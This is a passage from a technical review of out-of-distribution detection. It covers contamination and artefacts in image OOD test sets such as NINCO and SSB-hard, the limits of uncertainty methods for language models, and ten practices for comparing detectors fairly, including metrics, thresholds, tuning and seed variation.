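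### Where the comparison with images breaks down

Questions with several valid answers are much like ImageNet photographs that show several objects. In both cases, high uncertainty can be correct and is weak evidence that something is wrong. Both image classifiers and language models can also be confidently wrong. A network trained on cars and trucks classified dogs as trucks with high confidence, and a language model can repeat the same false answer in every sample, which makes the semantic entropy zero. Farquhar and colleagues therefore say that their method detects only arbitrary false answers. *Position: Uncertainty Quantification in LLMs is Just Unsupervised Clustering* extends this criticism to most current methods, because they measure whether a model's answers agree with each other, not whether they are true.

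Stronger image networks usually made near-OOD detection easier. For language models, however, *Why Don't You Know?* found that uncertainty methods performed worse when questions had several valid answers, and that the drop was largest for the most accurate models. Reasoning also made errors in long answers harder to rank.

The largest difference is that a language model has no clear boundary between ID and OOD inputs. An image classifier has a list of classes, so researchers can collect pictures of other things. A language model learns from text on many subjects, and its developers often don't publish that text, so Tomov and colleagues had to use Wikipedia as a stand-in. When Bakman and colleagues move a threshold from mathematics problems to trivia, the shift is between two test sets, and the model may have trained on text much like both. Newly generated tasks aren't clearly OOD either,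 because a model that has never seen a particular matrix product may have seen many examples of matrix multiplication.

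## Are the OOD test sets themselves sound?

A detector's score also depends on whether the images labelled OOD really are OOD, and on whether anything besides their content sets them apart from the ID images. Researchers have found OOD images that show a training class and whole training classes relabelled as unknown, both of which make tests too hard. Traces of image processing and differences in style between the ID and OOD images make tests too easy.

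### Training classes among the "unknown" images

Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, checked the OOD sets used with ImageNet-1K by searching 400 random images from each for objects from the 1,000 training classes, including objects in the background. They ignored images they could not decide on, at most 6.7% of a sample. The table shows nine of the sets.

| OOD test set | Images that show a training class (%) |
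|---|---|
| Places | 59.5 |
| Species | 57.0 |
| SSB-easy | 53.4 |
| SSB-hard | 41.6 |
| C-OOD | 38.2 |
| Textures | 25.6 |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2 |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9 |
| iNaturalist | 2.5 |

Some of these images come from a class that overlaps with a training class. Places has hayfields, and ImageNet-1K has a "hay" class. Fungi, the largest group in Hendrycks and colleagues' Species collection, mostly overlap with ImageNet's "mushroom" class. Other images happen to include something from a training class. The "striped" pictures in Textures often show zebras, and pictures of table knives often include a plate.

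Comparing class names does not prevent either problem. Huang and Li chose their Places categories by hand to avoid overlap, but more than half of the images still show a training class. ImageNet-21K classes are harder to compare because they can be broader or narrower than those of ImageNet-1K. For example, the "police dog" class is not linked to any other dog class, but most of its images show German shepherds, which are a training class.

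Choosing difficult images can make the contamination worse. ImageNet-O consists of images that a ResNet-50 classified with high confidence, and high confidence is appropriate when an image does show a training class. Suppose 5% of the candidate images show a training class, and the network is confident on 80% of those and on 10% of the others. Then about 30% of the images it is confident on show a training class. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) describes the same effect in ordinary image classification, where benchmarks made of images that models get wrong also accumulate wrong labels.

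The contaminated images count against a detector when it correctly treats them as in-distribution. Bitterwolf and colleagues give the example of an empty desert road with a pole beside it. A vision transformer confidently recognised the pole, which is an ImageNet class, so the test counted an error. A ResNet-50 missed the pole and had low confidence, so the test counted a success.

The next table shows how the vision transformer's FPR95 changed when Bitterwolf and colleagues removed the contaminated and unclear images. Values are in percent, with ID as the positive class.

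| Detector | Places, all 400 images | Places, cleaned | Species, all 400 images | Species, cleaned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 59.5 | 39.9 | 66.2 | 40.7 |
| Energy | 48.9 | 26.8 | 65.2 | 34.9 |
| ViM | 48.4 | 27.5 | 58.0 | 26.2 |
| Mahalanobis | 58.3 | 32.0 | 49.5 | 16.3 |

All four detectors are much better than they seemed. On Species, the Mahalanobis detector accepted 198 of the 400 images, but only 28 of those were really OOD. Its lead over the maximum softmax probability grew from 17 to 24 points. Contamination had hidden part of the difference between the methods, because every good detector accepts the known objects.

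The ranking of methods also changed. For a version of the same transformer that takes larger images, ViM was the best method on the older test sets and relative Mahalanobis distance was sixth. On NINCO, the new set that Bitterwolf and colleagues built, Mahalanobis distance was best and the relative version was second. NINCO also has different OOD classes, which could change the ranking even if the older sets were uncontaminated. On cleaned samples from eleven older sets, ViM and Mahalanobis distance tied at 22.4% and the relative version came third, so cleaning seems to explain only part of the change.

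### What contamination does to the ImageNet results

Contamination also limits the highest score that a sensible detector can reach. If a share $s$ of the OOD images looks to a detector just like ID images, then

$$\text{AUROC} \le 1 - \frac{s}{2}$$

The limit for SSB-hard is about 79%. This matters for the comparison between small and large images because SSB-hard makes up half of OpenOOD v1.5's near-OOD average on ImageNet. OpenOOD v1.5 removed 1,203 overlapping images from Tiny ImageNet and 1,305 from Places for the CIFAR benchmarks, but left SSB-hard unchanged.

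Part of the drop from CIFAR-10 to ImageNet-1K therefore probably comes from wrong labels. In tests by Rozumnyi and colleagues, the best AUROC for a ResNet-50 was 78.3% on SSB-hard and 86.5% on NINCO. If wrong labels explained that whole 8.2-point gap, they would lower the near-OOD average by about 4 points. The unknown classes in SSB-hard may also be harder to detect, which would make the effect smaller.

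EVA-02-L, the strongest network in those tests, reached 92.7% on SSB-hard, which is well above the limit, so it must have rated many pictures of training classes as unusual. Some of these pictures may really be unusual, with the known object small or half hidden. But the network also learned from ImageNet-21K labels, which have narrower classes. For example, rainbow lorikeets count as unknown in the SSB sets, although "lorikeet" is an ImageNet-1K class. A network that has learned the two names as separate classes can raise its score by rejecting rainbow lorikeets, which it should accept.

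The reverse fault, unknown objects among the ID test images, is much rarer. The 655 images in Fi-ImageNet-1K are 1.3% of ImageNet's validation set, too few to lower an AUROC by more than about a point.

### How NINCO was built

Bitterwolf and colleagues concluded that building a clean and difficult OOD set for ImageNet requires looking at every image. An automatic filter would have to solve the same problem that the test poses. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), an audit of a collection of scanned documents, supports this view. Its automatic checks found only 10.5% to 22.8% of the wrong labels, because the model used for checking had learned from the same wrong labels. The manual review took seven annotators about two years.

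NINCO stands for "No ImageNet Class Objects". Its makers built it in three steps:

1. They chose candidate classes from existing datasets and websites, and used dictionaries, Wikipedia and biological classifications to decide whether each one was really new. They rejected the Sumatran orangutan, because an ImageNet class includes the word "orangutan", but a northern elephant seal counts as new because it lacks the external ears of a sea lion.
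2. They looked at every image themselves, next to a transformer's five best guesses among the training classes. This helped them remember all 1,000 classes, although an object that the network missed was easier to overlook.
3. They removed any image in which a training class was even partly visible, any unclear image, and any image that did not show the new class, such as a photograph of animal tracks.

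The images cover 64 new classes, so a user can see which kinds of object a detector misses. The best combination, a transformer with the Mahalanobis distance, accepted 98% of the Galápagos fur seals, which networks often mistake for sea lions, and 84% of the donuts, which look like bagels.

Even clean photographs can't reveal every weakness, so Bitterwolf and colleagues added 17 sets of artificial images, such as noise and plain colours, which a covered or broken camera could produce. They counted a detector as failing a set if it accepted more than 10% of the images. With ConvNeXt-B, the Mahalanobis distance accepted every black, white and grey image, while the maximum softmax probability accepted none. ViM and both versions of the Mahalanobis distance each failed several sets on at least 21 of 26 networks.

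### Traces of resizing

Researchers who used CIFAR as ID data needed OOD images of 32 × 32 pixels, so they often shrank photographs from Tiny ImageNet and LSUN, a collection of scenes. The shrunken versions that came into use with the ODIN paper contain visible artefacts.

Resizing can reveal which images are OOD because there are several ways to shrink a photograph. Suppose fine detail makes each pixel's brightness in a 256 × 256 photograph vary independently with a standard deviation of 16. Shrinking the photograph to 32 × 32 by averaging each 8 × 8 block of pixels reduces the standard deviation to 2, while keeping only one pixel from each block leaves it at 16 and makes the picture look jagged.

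If the ID images were shrunk by averaging and the OOD images were not, a score that measured only the difference between neighbouring pixels would have an AUROC of nearly 100%. If both sets were shrunk by averaging, the AUROC would fall to 50%, as long as the original photographs were equally detailed. A detector could therefore do very well on the faulty version without any information about objects.

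Tack, Mo and colleagues (2020), in *CSI*, released repaired versions of both sets to test their own detector on OOD images closer to the training data. Zhang and colleagues left the faulty versions out of OpenOOD v1.5 on the grounds that the artefacts make detection trivial. They also surveyed more than 100 papers on OOD detection and related tasks and found that several had used unrealistic or faulty test data. A high AUROC on "LSUN (resized)" in an older paper is therefore weak evidence that the detector can find new classes.

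A quick way to find such shortcuts is to test a method that has no access to the content of the images, as *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak* (2026) recommends for medical data. In public collections of brain scans, the source of a scan was related to its diagnosis, and a classifier that read only the file headers would have revealed this within minutes. For OOD sets, the equivalent is a score based on file size, image shape or the difference between neighbouring pixels. If such a score separates the ID and OOD images, a good result from a neural network is hard to interpret.

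### Changes of style that count as new classes

A difference in style can have the same effect as a resizing artefact, even when the images were processed correctly. Most images in NINCO and OpenImage-O come from outside ImageNet and may differ from ImageNet photographs in framing, lighting or camera.

Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023), in *ImageNet-OOD*, tried to remove this difference by taking all their OOD images from ImageNet-21K, whose makers collected images in the same way as for ImageNet-1K. They then had to deal with the overlapping classes. They excluded:

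- every ImageNet-1K class, along with all broader and narrower classes, such as "frozen dessert", which includes ice cream
- all living things, because the hierarchy of names is inconsistent there and does not connect "herbivore" with cattle
- classes that a network could reasonably treat as part of a training class, as a classifier of dogs and vehicles might treat a cat as one of the animals
- classes that look the same as a training class, such as violas and violins

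Choosing the classes by hand took 20 hours, and removing mislabelled images took another 6, which left 31,807 images in 637 classes. If one person removed the mislabelled images, they spent less than a second on each image, so some images probably still have known objects in the background. The set also can't test whether a detector notices an unfamiliar animal. This matters because ImageNet-1K has hundreds of animal classes, and some of the hardest classes in NINCO are animals.

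Yang and colleagues compared the set's new classes with the new styles in ImageNet-R, which has drawings, sculptures and other renditions of training classes. They used a separate network to measure how far each image was from its nearest ImageNet-1K image, then divided both sets into 100 groups by this distance. At similar distances, newer detectors such as energy, ViM and ReAct reacted more strongly to the new styles than to the new classes.

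Two further checks support the same conclusion. Zooming in on a photograph of an ostrich did not change the network's prediction, but the photograph fell by almost 40% in a ranking with the ImageNet-OOD images by ViM or ReAct score. The detectors responded strongly to changes of style even on networks with random weights. These networks have learned no classes, so that response can't be evidence that a detector recognises new ones.

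Yang and colleagues tested nine detectors on 13 networks. On ImageNet-OOD, which mostly controls for style, the newer detectors hardly improved on the maximum softmax probability. The researchers attribute the earlier gains largely to how detectors treat ID images that the network misclassifies.

An example shows how this can raise a score. Suppose a network classifies 80% of the ID images correctly, and two detectors both score these as less unusual than any OOD image. The detectors give the OOD images the same scores and differ only on the misclassified 20%. Detector A gives these about the same scores as the OOD images, so its AUROC is 0.8 × 100% + 0.2 × 50% = 90%. Detector B gives them the same scores as the other ID images, so its AUROC is 100%. But A separates correct from incorrect predictions perfectly, while B does no better than chance. A user who mainly wants to avoid errors should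 prefer A, despite its lower AUROC for new classes.

### Requiring detectors to accept altered images

Another remedy for sensitivity to style is to penalise it, as the full-spectrum version of OpenOOD does. For ImageNet-1K, the images that a detector must accept as ID include 10,000 corrupted images, 30,000 from ImageNet-R, and 10,000 from ImageNet-V2, a newly collected test set. The other 45,000 are ordinary ID images.

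The table shows near-OOD AUROC in percent. Because AUROC on a mixture of ID images is a weighted average, we can calculate the last column from the other two.

| Method | Ordinary ID images | Ordinary and altered | Altered only (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 76.0 | 60.8 | 47 |
| GradNorm | 73.0 | 62.7 | 53 |
| MOS | 72.9 | 66.2 | 60 |

The maximum softmax probability is slightly worse than chance on the altered images, so slightly more often than not it rates a picture of a known class in a new style as more unusual than an ordinary picture of a new class. MOS, which sorts the classes into groups, lost the least performance. The best result, 69.7%, came from a network trained with AugMix and paired with SHE, a detector that compares an image's features with a stored pattern for each class. AugMix trains the network on distorted images, which may have made its features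 less sensitive to style.

The full-spectrum test expects a detector to accept all these images, which is fair if the detector is meant to find new classes but misleading if it is meant to catch the network's mistakes. Zhang and colleagues argue that rejecting them wastes the network's ability to recognise known classes in altered pictures. But the ResNet-50 classifies 76.2% of the ordinary images correctly and 54.4% of the mixture, which implies about 35% of the altered ones. A detector that flags the altered images therefore prevents many errors, even though it gets a lower full-spectrum score.

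### Training classes relabelled as unknown

Treating a known class as unknown produces a sound near-OOD test only if that class is also removed from the training data. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) describes what happens when it is not removed.

The test used scanned documents from the tobacco industry, with memos as the OOD class. The detector, PRS, switches off parts of a network and measures how much a document's features change. Its AUROC was 32.6%, far below chance. The network had trained on memos, and the detector had used the same memos to learn what ordinary documents look like, so it rated them as more typical than new documents from the other classes. An earlier audit by Balachandran had instead reported the poor result as a real weakness on near-OOD data.

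Balachandran deleted the memos from the training data, retrained the network, and repeated the test. The table shows AUROC in percent, averaged over five training runs.

| Method | Memos in the training data | Memos removed |
|---|---|---|
| PRS | 32.6 | 91.1 |
| Mahalanobis | 55.5 | 93.7 |
| k-nearest neighbours | 63.4 | 92.4 |
| Linear classifier given the ID and OOD labels | 100.0 | 98.5 |

The last row suggested a way to find this mistake without retraining. A network learns to separate its training classes, so a linear classifier trained with labels can pick out a leaked class almost perfectly. Detectors that don't use labels fail because the leaked class is part of the data they learned as normal. A class that is new but difficult should be hard for both. Macintosh hardware was such a class in a test on newsgroup posts, where the detectors without labels scored 51% to 60% and the classifier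 with labels reached only 88%.

The rule flags a test if the labelled classifier has an AUROC of at least 95% and the better of the Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour detectors is below 65%. Balachandran tried it on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with two types of network. The rule caught 18 of 20 deliberate leaks and wrongly flagged one of 32 clean tests. Both missed leaks involved the CIFAR-10 class "cat".

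The first half of the rule did little to separate clean tests from leaked ones, since the labelled classifier scored at least 94% in all 52. A more reliable check is to remove the suspect class from the data used to fit the detector, without retraining the network, and see whether the detector's AUROC rises. In the 20 leaked tests, removing the class raised the better detector's AUROC from 25–78% to 81–100%.

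Balachandran then applied the rule to 24 standard pairs of ID and OOD datasets, and it flagged one, a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-100 with CIFAR-10 as OOD. The labelled classifier scored 95.3% there and the best detector 63.5%. The same pair had caused the false alarm. It contains no leak, because CIFAR-10 images are not in the CIFAR-100 training data, and it is hard only because the classes look alike. The rule did not flag a vision transformer on the same pair. The audit did not cover ImageNet, where hard pairs are common and more false alarms seem likely.

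The audit's rule checks only for training data in the wrong place, so a pair can pass and still be unsound. One pair that passed has CIFAR-10 as ID and STL-10 as OOD, although nine of the ten STL-10 classes are also in CIFAR-10. A detector that ignored style and recognised every class perfectly would have an AUROC of only 55% on this pair, because it would perform at chance on the nine shared classes and perfectly on the tenth. The detectors in the audit reached 77% and 80%, so they must have responded mainly to differences between the two collections of photographs.

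## How should methods be compared fairly?

Even with clean test images, the winner of a comparison can depend on the metric, the network, the tuning or the random seed. The ten steps below guard against this.

### 1. State the decision

The best method for one user may be a poor choice for another. A hospital that sends doubtful scans to a doctor needs a score that finds the model's mistakes, while a biologist looking for unknown species needs one that finds new classes. A chemist choosing a batch of molecules needs joint predictions, which should be evaluated with a test such as dyadic sampling.

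Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, argue that most OOD research uses tests that don't match its stated aim. Papers often say they aim to catch a classifier's mistakes, but then test whether a detector can tell one dataset from another. A detector can do well on that test by accepting ID images that the classifier gets wrong.

Jaeger and colleagues tested how well confidence scores detect errors on ordinary images, altered images and images from new classes. No published method they tried beat the maximum softmax probability across the whole range. The table compares two scores for vision transformers with CIFAR-100 as the in-distribution data. The values are error rates among accepted predictions, averaged over all thresholds, so lower is better. Every prediction on a new class counts as an error.

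| Test images | Maximum softmax (%) | Mahalanobis (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.4 | 2.1 |
| Corrupted | 6.9 | 8.3 |
| Unfamiliar kinds of a known class | 7.0 | 15.8 |
| New classes from CIFAR-10 | 23.8 | 21.9 |
| New classes from Tiny ImageNet | 25.5 | 22.2 |
| House numbers | 45.6 | 47.0 |

The Mahalanobis distance does better than the softmax score on two of the three sets of new classes and worse on everything else. Results from only those two sets would favor the Mahalanobis distance, but a hospital worried about blurry scans would be better off with the softmax score.

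Jaeger and colleagues accept that error detection can't replace OOD detection when there is no classifier, as in a search for anomalies in unlabelled data. Some users also need to respond differently to errors and OOD inputs, for example by getting a second opinion on a misread scan but adding a new category for a new disease. *A noisy elephant in the room* (2024) reports that existing detectors separate misclassified ID images from OOD images poorly, so their scores are a weak guide to which response is needed.

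Researchers who claim to make a classifier safer should report how well their method detects the classifier's errors, and those who claim to find new classes should report OOD detection. For tests on new classes, Jaeger and colleagues suggest leaving out the ID images that the classifier gets wrong, so that flagging them doesn't affect a detector's score.

### 2. Measure the errors that remain after referral

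If a model refers its least certain cases to a doctor, the important number is the error rate among the cases it keeps. A risk–coverage curve plots this error rate against coverage, which here means the share of cases kept. The coverage of prediction intervals is a different quantity. A referral curve, like those in the retinal studies, shows the same information by plotting accuracy on the kept cases against the share of cases referred.

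Suppose two methods each make ten predictions and get seven right. If we rank each method's predictions from most to least confident, method A's errors are in places 1, 9 and 10, and method B's are in places 5, 7 and 8.

| Cases referred | Error rate of A on the rest | Error rate of B on the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 12.5% | 37.5% |
| 5 | 20% | 20% |
| 6 | 25% | 0% |
| 9 | 100% | 0% |

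Methods A and B both have an AUROC of 67% for detecting errors, but a clinic should choose A if its doctors can check two cases in ten and B if they can check six in ten.

The area under the risk–coverage curve (AURC) averages the error rate over every possible number of cases kept. It is 32% for A and 17% for B. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) argues that AURC gives confident errors too much weight. For example, A's most confident prediction is wrong, so its error rate is 100% with one case kept and 50% with two.

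Their alternative, AUGRC, divides the number of undetected errors by all the cases, including the referred ones, before averaging. If $a$ is the classifier's accuracy and AUROC measures error detection,

$$\text{AUGRC} = (1 - \text{AUROC})\,a(1-a) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-a)^2$$

This gives 11.5% for both A and B. When Traub and colleagues ranked 13 confidence scores, switching from AURC to AUGRC changed the top three on five of six datasets. On CIFAR-10, one method had higher accuracy and a higher AUROC than Monte Carlo dropout but a worse AURC, because of a few confident errors on ambiguous or mislabelled images.

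Jaeger and colleagues had recommended AURC two years earlier, and Jaeger co-wrote both papers. AUGRC is the better summary when nobody knows how many cases the model will refer. But if a clinic will act only on the most confident predictions, A's confident error is a serious problem. The safest approach is to show the whole curve and mark the range of referral rates the user can handle.

### 3. Allow for how rare OOD inputs are

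Suppose a detector catches 95% of OOD inputs and wrongly flags 5% of ID inputs. If a share $\pi$ of all inputs is OOD, the share of alarms that are right is

$$\frac{0.95\,\pi}{0.95\,\pi + 0.05\,(1-\pi)}$$

| Share of inputs that are OOD | Alarms per 100,000 inputs | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 50,000 | 95% |
| 1 in 10 | 14,000 | 68% |
| 1 in 100 | 5,900 | 16% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 5,090 | 1.9% |

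In the last row, someone has to check 5,090 inputs to find 95 that are OOD. The detector is still useful, since only about 1 in 19,000 of the accepted inputs is OOD, compared with 1 in 1,000 of all inputs. Whether this is worth the work depends on how much harm a missed OOD input would do.

This detector would count as excellent. If ID and OOD scores both follow normal distributions with the same spread, its AUROC is about 99%. Raising the threshold until the detector flags only 0.1% of ID inputs would make 37% of its alarms correct, but it would then catch only 58% of OOD inputs.

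AUPR and detection accuracy (the share of inputs that the detector sorts correctly) depend on how common OOD inputs are, while AUROC and FPR95 do not. When one input in a thousand is OOD, a detector that never raises an alarm is 99.9% accurate. Researchers should state the share of OOD inputs in their test and calculate the number of false alarms at a realistic share. If the real share is unknown, a table like the one above can cover several possibilities.

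### 4. Use one threshold for every test set

AUROC compares the ID data with one OOD dataset at a time, so it doesn't show whether a single threshold works for all the OOD datasets. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023), in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, point out that a deployed detector has only one threshold, which its user has to choose before seeing the OOD inputs.

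They illustrate this with two detectors for CIFAR-10, ODIN and SNGP. SNGP trains a network to preserve distances between inputs and adds an approximate Gaussian process as the last layer. The table shows the share of OOD images each detector misses when its threshold flags 5% of ID images.

| OOD test set | ODIN, AUROC (%) | ODIN, missed (%) | SNGP, AUROC (%) | SNGP, missed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
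| Tiny ImageNet | 99.1 | 4.3 | 97.4 | 14.1 |
| LSUN | 97.9 | 11.4 | 99.1 | 5.0 |
| SVHN | 89.9 | 50.9 | 99.1 | 5.0 |

Results also depend on how researchers set the threshold. When Humblot-Renaux and colleagues chose it using CIFAR-100 as a separate OOD dataset, ODIN missed only 17% of the SVHN images but wrongly flagged 20% of the ID images. A paper should report both kinds of error and how the threshold was chosen.

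Humblot-Renaux and colleagues also criticise AUROC for ignoring the size of the gap between ID and OOD scores. If one detector gives every ID image 0.1 and every OOD image 0.9, and another gives them 0.49 and 0.51, both have an AUROC of 100%. But a small error in setting the threshold could make the second detector misclassify every ID image or every OOD image.

Their proposed metric, AUTC, averages the two error rates over all thresholds from 0 to 1. The average works out to a simple formula:

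$$\text{AUTC} = \frac{1 + \text{mean ID score} - \text{mean OOD score}}{2}$$

A lower AUTC is better, and the two detectors get 0.10 and 0.49. However, AUTC depends on the scale of the scores. Halving the first detector's scores raises its AUTC to 0.30, although a user who also halves the threshold makes the same decisions. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues acknowledge that such transformations change AUTC. Setting a threshold on one set of images and measuring the errors on another is a more direct test, and it works for scores on any scale.

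### 5. Change one factor at a time

CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-1K differ in many ways, so finding out why detection gets worse requires pairs of experiments that differ in only one factor.

| Factor | What to change | What to keep the same |
|---|---|---|
| Input dimension | Enlarge 64 × 64 photographs to 224 × 224 | Photographs, classes, type of network |
| Detail | Replace the enlarged photographs with 224 × 224 originals | Input dimension, classes, type of network |
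| Number of classes | Draw several random subsets of the classes | Images per class, OOD sets, type of network |
| Closeness | Switch from far-OOD to near-OOD images | ID data, trained network |
| Features | Switch to another network | ID and OOD images, detector |

Enlarging a photograph from 64 × 64 to 224 × 224 pixels gives about 12 times as many input values but adds no information. If detection is worse on the enlarged photographs, extra detail cannot be the reason.

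Training can change a network's features even when its architecture stays the same. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) therefore compares 21 post-hoc detectors on ResNet-50 models trained in different ways.

Networks with the same name can also differ in design. In *Why Out-of-Distribution Detection Experiments Are Not Reliable*, Szyc, Walkowiak and Maciejewski (2023) trained three public versions of a ResNet with about 100 layers on CIFAR-10. Their accuracies were between 92.9% and 94.5%, but the maximum logit's AUROC on SVHN ranged from 70% to 89%.

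### 6. Give every detector the same trained network

Post-hoc detectors can all use one trained network, so any difference in their results must come from the detectors. Other methods, such as Monte Carlo dropout, change how the network learns and which predictions are wrong, so a worse classifier can appear to have a better uncertainty score.

AUROC for error detection can improve even when a network makes more errors. Suppose a network makes 10 errors in 100 predictions and detects them with an AUROC of 80%. A second network makes the same errors and also misclassifies ten easy images, with very low confidence. The low confidence makes these extra errors easy to detect, so AUROC rises to about 90% while accuracy falls from 90% to 80%. AUGRC, for which lower is better, rises from 2.3% to 3.6%, correctly showing that the second network is worse.

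ConfidNet trains an extra part of the network to estimate the probability of the correct class. In its original evaluation, it had a higher AUROC for detecting errors than Monte Carlo dropout on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Jaeger and colleagues confirmed this, but found that dropout also made the classifier more accurate. Dropout had the better AURC on both datasets, with 6.7% compared with 7.3% on CIFAR-100 and only a slight difference on CIFAR-10.

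When a method requires changes to training, researchers should keep the architecture and the rest of the training recipe the same. They should also report accuracy alongside a metric that takes accuracy into account.

### 7. Include simple baselines and give them equal effort

Every comparison should include the maximum softmax probability and the maximum logit, because they take almost no extra computation and often do well. Researchers also have to compute them correctly. In 32-bit floating point, for example, probabilities of $1 - 10^{-8}$ and $1 - 10^{-10}$ both round to 1, so their order is lost.

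For a vision transformer on CIFAR-10, Jaeger and colleagues found that switching from 32-bit to 64-bit precision raised the softmax score's AUROC for detecting errors from 85.9% to 94.9%. A new method could therefore seem 9 points better than the softmax baseline just because it avoids the 32-bit rounding.

Unequal tuning gives a similar false lead to the method with more settings to try, even if none of them helps. Suppose all settings of a method are equally good, and chance shifts each measured AUROC independently with a standard deviation of 1 point. On average, the best of 10 settings will look about 1.5 points better than it is, and the best of 100 about 2.5 points better.

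A method's settings can greatly affect its results. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) reports that on photographs of skin marked with ink, the Mahalanobis detector's AUROC depended heavily on which layer of a ResNet-18 supplied the features. For each type of mark, the paper gives each method's result at the best of a wide range of settings. This avoids penalizing a method for a bad default, but the results are upper limits, since a user would not know which setting to choose.

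Tuning on test images is defensible when it helps only the competing methods. Lee and Kang gave four rival detectors the settings that worked best on the test images, while their own score had no settings to tune, so if it still performs better, better tuning can't be the reason.

Comparisons should also account for computing time and memory. Zhang and colleagues found that, on batches of 200 ImageNet photographs, the maximum softmax probability, the maximum logit and ReAct added little to a ResNet-50's running time. Other methods, including k-nearest neighbours and ASH, could increase it by orders of magnitude. The nearest-neighbour detector also needs about 10.5 gigabytes of memory to store 2,048 features for each of ImageNet's 1.28 million training images at 32 bits per number. An ensemble of five networks should be compared with a single network that takes as much computation to train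 and run.

### 8. Keep OOD data for training, tuning and testing separate

Some methods train on OOD images, and others use them to choose a setting. If the same classes appear in the test, the detector only has to recognise what it was trained or tuned on. In the first version of OpenOOD, some OOD training classes overlapped with the test classes. Zhang and colleagues removed the overlap in version 1.5.

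Keeping the outlier training images and the OOD test images in separate classes does not always make a comparison fair. In OpenOOD's CIFAR-100 benchmark, outlier exposure had the best near-OOD AUROC, at 88.3%, but the outliers it trained on resemble images in Tiny ImageNet, one of the two near-OOD test sets. On far-OOD images, its AUROC was only 81.4%, below the 82.9% of relative Mahalanobis distance, which uses no OOD images.

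The ID images used for tuning should also be separate. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), for example, sets aside 1,000 test images from CIFAR or 5,000 from ImageNet for tuning.

Researchers disagree about whether tuning should use any OOD data. Some object that a user can't collect examples of the unknown. Others argue that many users can anticipate some of the unfamiliar inputs, such as scans of the wrong organ, and should use them.

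Lee and Kang's results suggest that whether a method can safely be tuned on OOD data depends on how much it learns from that data. Tuning a single constant was safe, but fitting their linear rule was not. With a threshold that accepts 95% of ID images, the rule accepted 5% of OOD images from ImageNet test sets it had been fitted on, but 35% from sets it had not. With CIFAR-100 as ID, the share rose from 26% to 80%. Rules like this need to be tested on whole datasets that were not used for fitting, as OD-test requires.

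A third option is to create artificial OOD data from the ID data. In *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data*, Mondal, Xie and colleagues (2026) train on some ID classes and treat the others as OOD. They note that earlier ways of simulating OOD data, such as altering ID images to mislead the classifier, have their own settings to choose.

When Lee and Kang tried the method on CIFAR-100, the selected constant varied about tenfold depending on which classes they left out. The tuned detector also did worse than their score with no constant. Tuning without OOD data is therefore possible but not yet reliable. Until it is, papers can report results with and without OOD tuning data separately, so readers can use the ones that match their situation.

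### 9. Repeat the training and give intervals

Szyc and colleagues trained the same ResNet on CIFAR-10 ten times, changing only the random seed. Accuracy hardly varied, with a standard deviation of about 0.3 points. For five of the seven detectors, the table shows the difference in AUROC between the best and worst runs, and their ranks among the seven.

| Detector | SVHN, range in points | SVHN, ranks | CIFAR-100, range in points | CIFAR-100, ranks |
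|---|---|---|---|---|
| k-nearest neighbours | 50.0 | 1–7 | 24.1 | 4–7 |
| Mahalanobis | 23.0 | 4–7 | 21.5 | 4–6 |
| Maximum softmax | 3.3 | 1–3 | 1.3 | 3 |
| Maximum logit | 4.8 | 1–5 | 1.3 | 2 |
| Energy | 4.8 | 2–6 | 1.3 | 1 |

On SVHN, the nearest-neighbour detector could come first or last depending only on the seed. This much variation isn't typical. In OpenOOD v1.5, the same kind of detector on a ResNet-18 varied by only about 0.2 points over three runs. Its near-OOD AUROC was about 91%, compared with an average of 64% on CIFAR-100 in the experiment by Szyc and colleagues. Their networks therefore seem to have had unusually poor features for this detector, although this wasn't apparent from their classification accuracy.

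The number of runs needed depends on the detector. From the ten runs on SVHN, we calculate a 95% confidence interval of ±0.8 points for the average AUROC of the maximum softmax probability. With the same variation and only three runs, the interval would be ±2.7 points, which is larger than many published improvements. For the nearest-neighbour detector, the interval is ±11 points even with ten runs.

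Detectors should be compared on the same runs, because the difference between two detectors can vary much less from run to run than either one's score. On CIFAR-100, energy averaged 87.77% and the maximum logit 87.74%, each with a standard deviation of 0.42 points. The intervals overlap almost completely, but energy scored higher in all ten runs. Its lead is probably real, but at 0.03 points it is far too small to matter.

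Resampling the test images takes less compute than retraining, but it measures a different kind of variation. Szyc and colleagues drew 100 random sets of 10,000 OOD images and found that AUROC changed by only about a point. An interval based on test images alone would therefore have left out most of the uncertainty in the nearest-neighbour results.

Traub and colleagues resampled their test sets 500 times, averaged most of their results over several training runs, and corrected their significance tests for the number of comparisons. More resampling can make even a tiny difference significant in such tests, so an interval for the size of the difference is more informative.

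Retraining on ImageNet-1K with several seeds is too expensive for many groups, and OpenOOD v1.5 reports only one run per method on that dataset. Testing several public networks is a reasonable substitute, though it mixes the effect of the seed with differences in network design.

### 10. Report near-OOD, far-OOD and worst results

In step 4, ODIN missed an average of 22% of OOD images across the three test sets, but 51% of the SVHN images. A user who expects inputs like house numbers needs the SVHN figure.

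The average also depends on how the datasets are weighted. SSB-hard has about 56% of the OOD images in OpenOOD's ImageNet-1K benchmark, so it would dominate the result if researchers pooled all the images. The CIFAR-100 benchmark has two near-OOD and four far-OOD datasets. Lee and Kang found that averaging within each group first, instead of averaging all six datasets directly, changed some results by more than one point of AUROC.

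The worst result needs checking before anyone relies on it. The worst score tends to fall as a study adds datasets, and it may come from a contaminated one. Looking through a sample of that dataset's images will show whether the detector really failed.

### Can a public leaderboard choose a detector?

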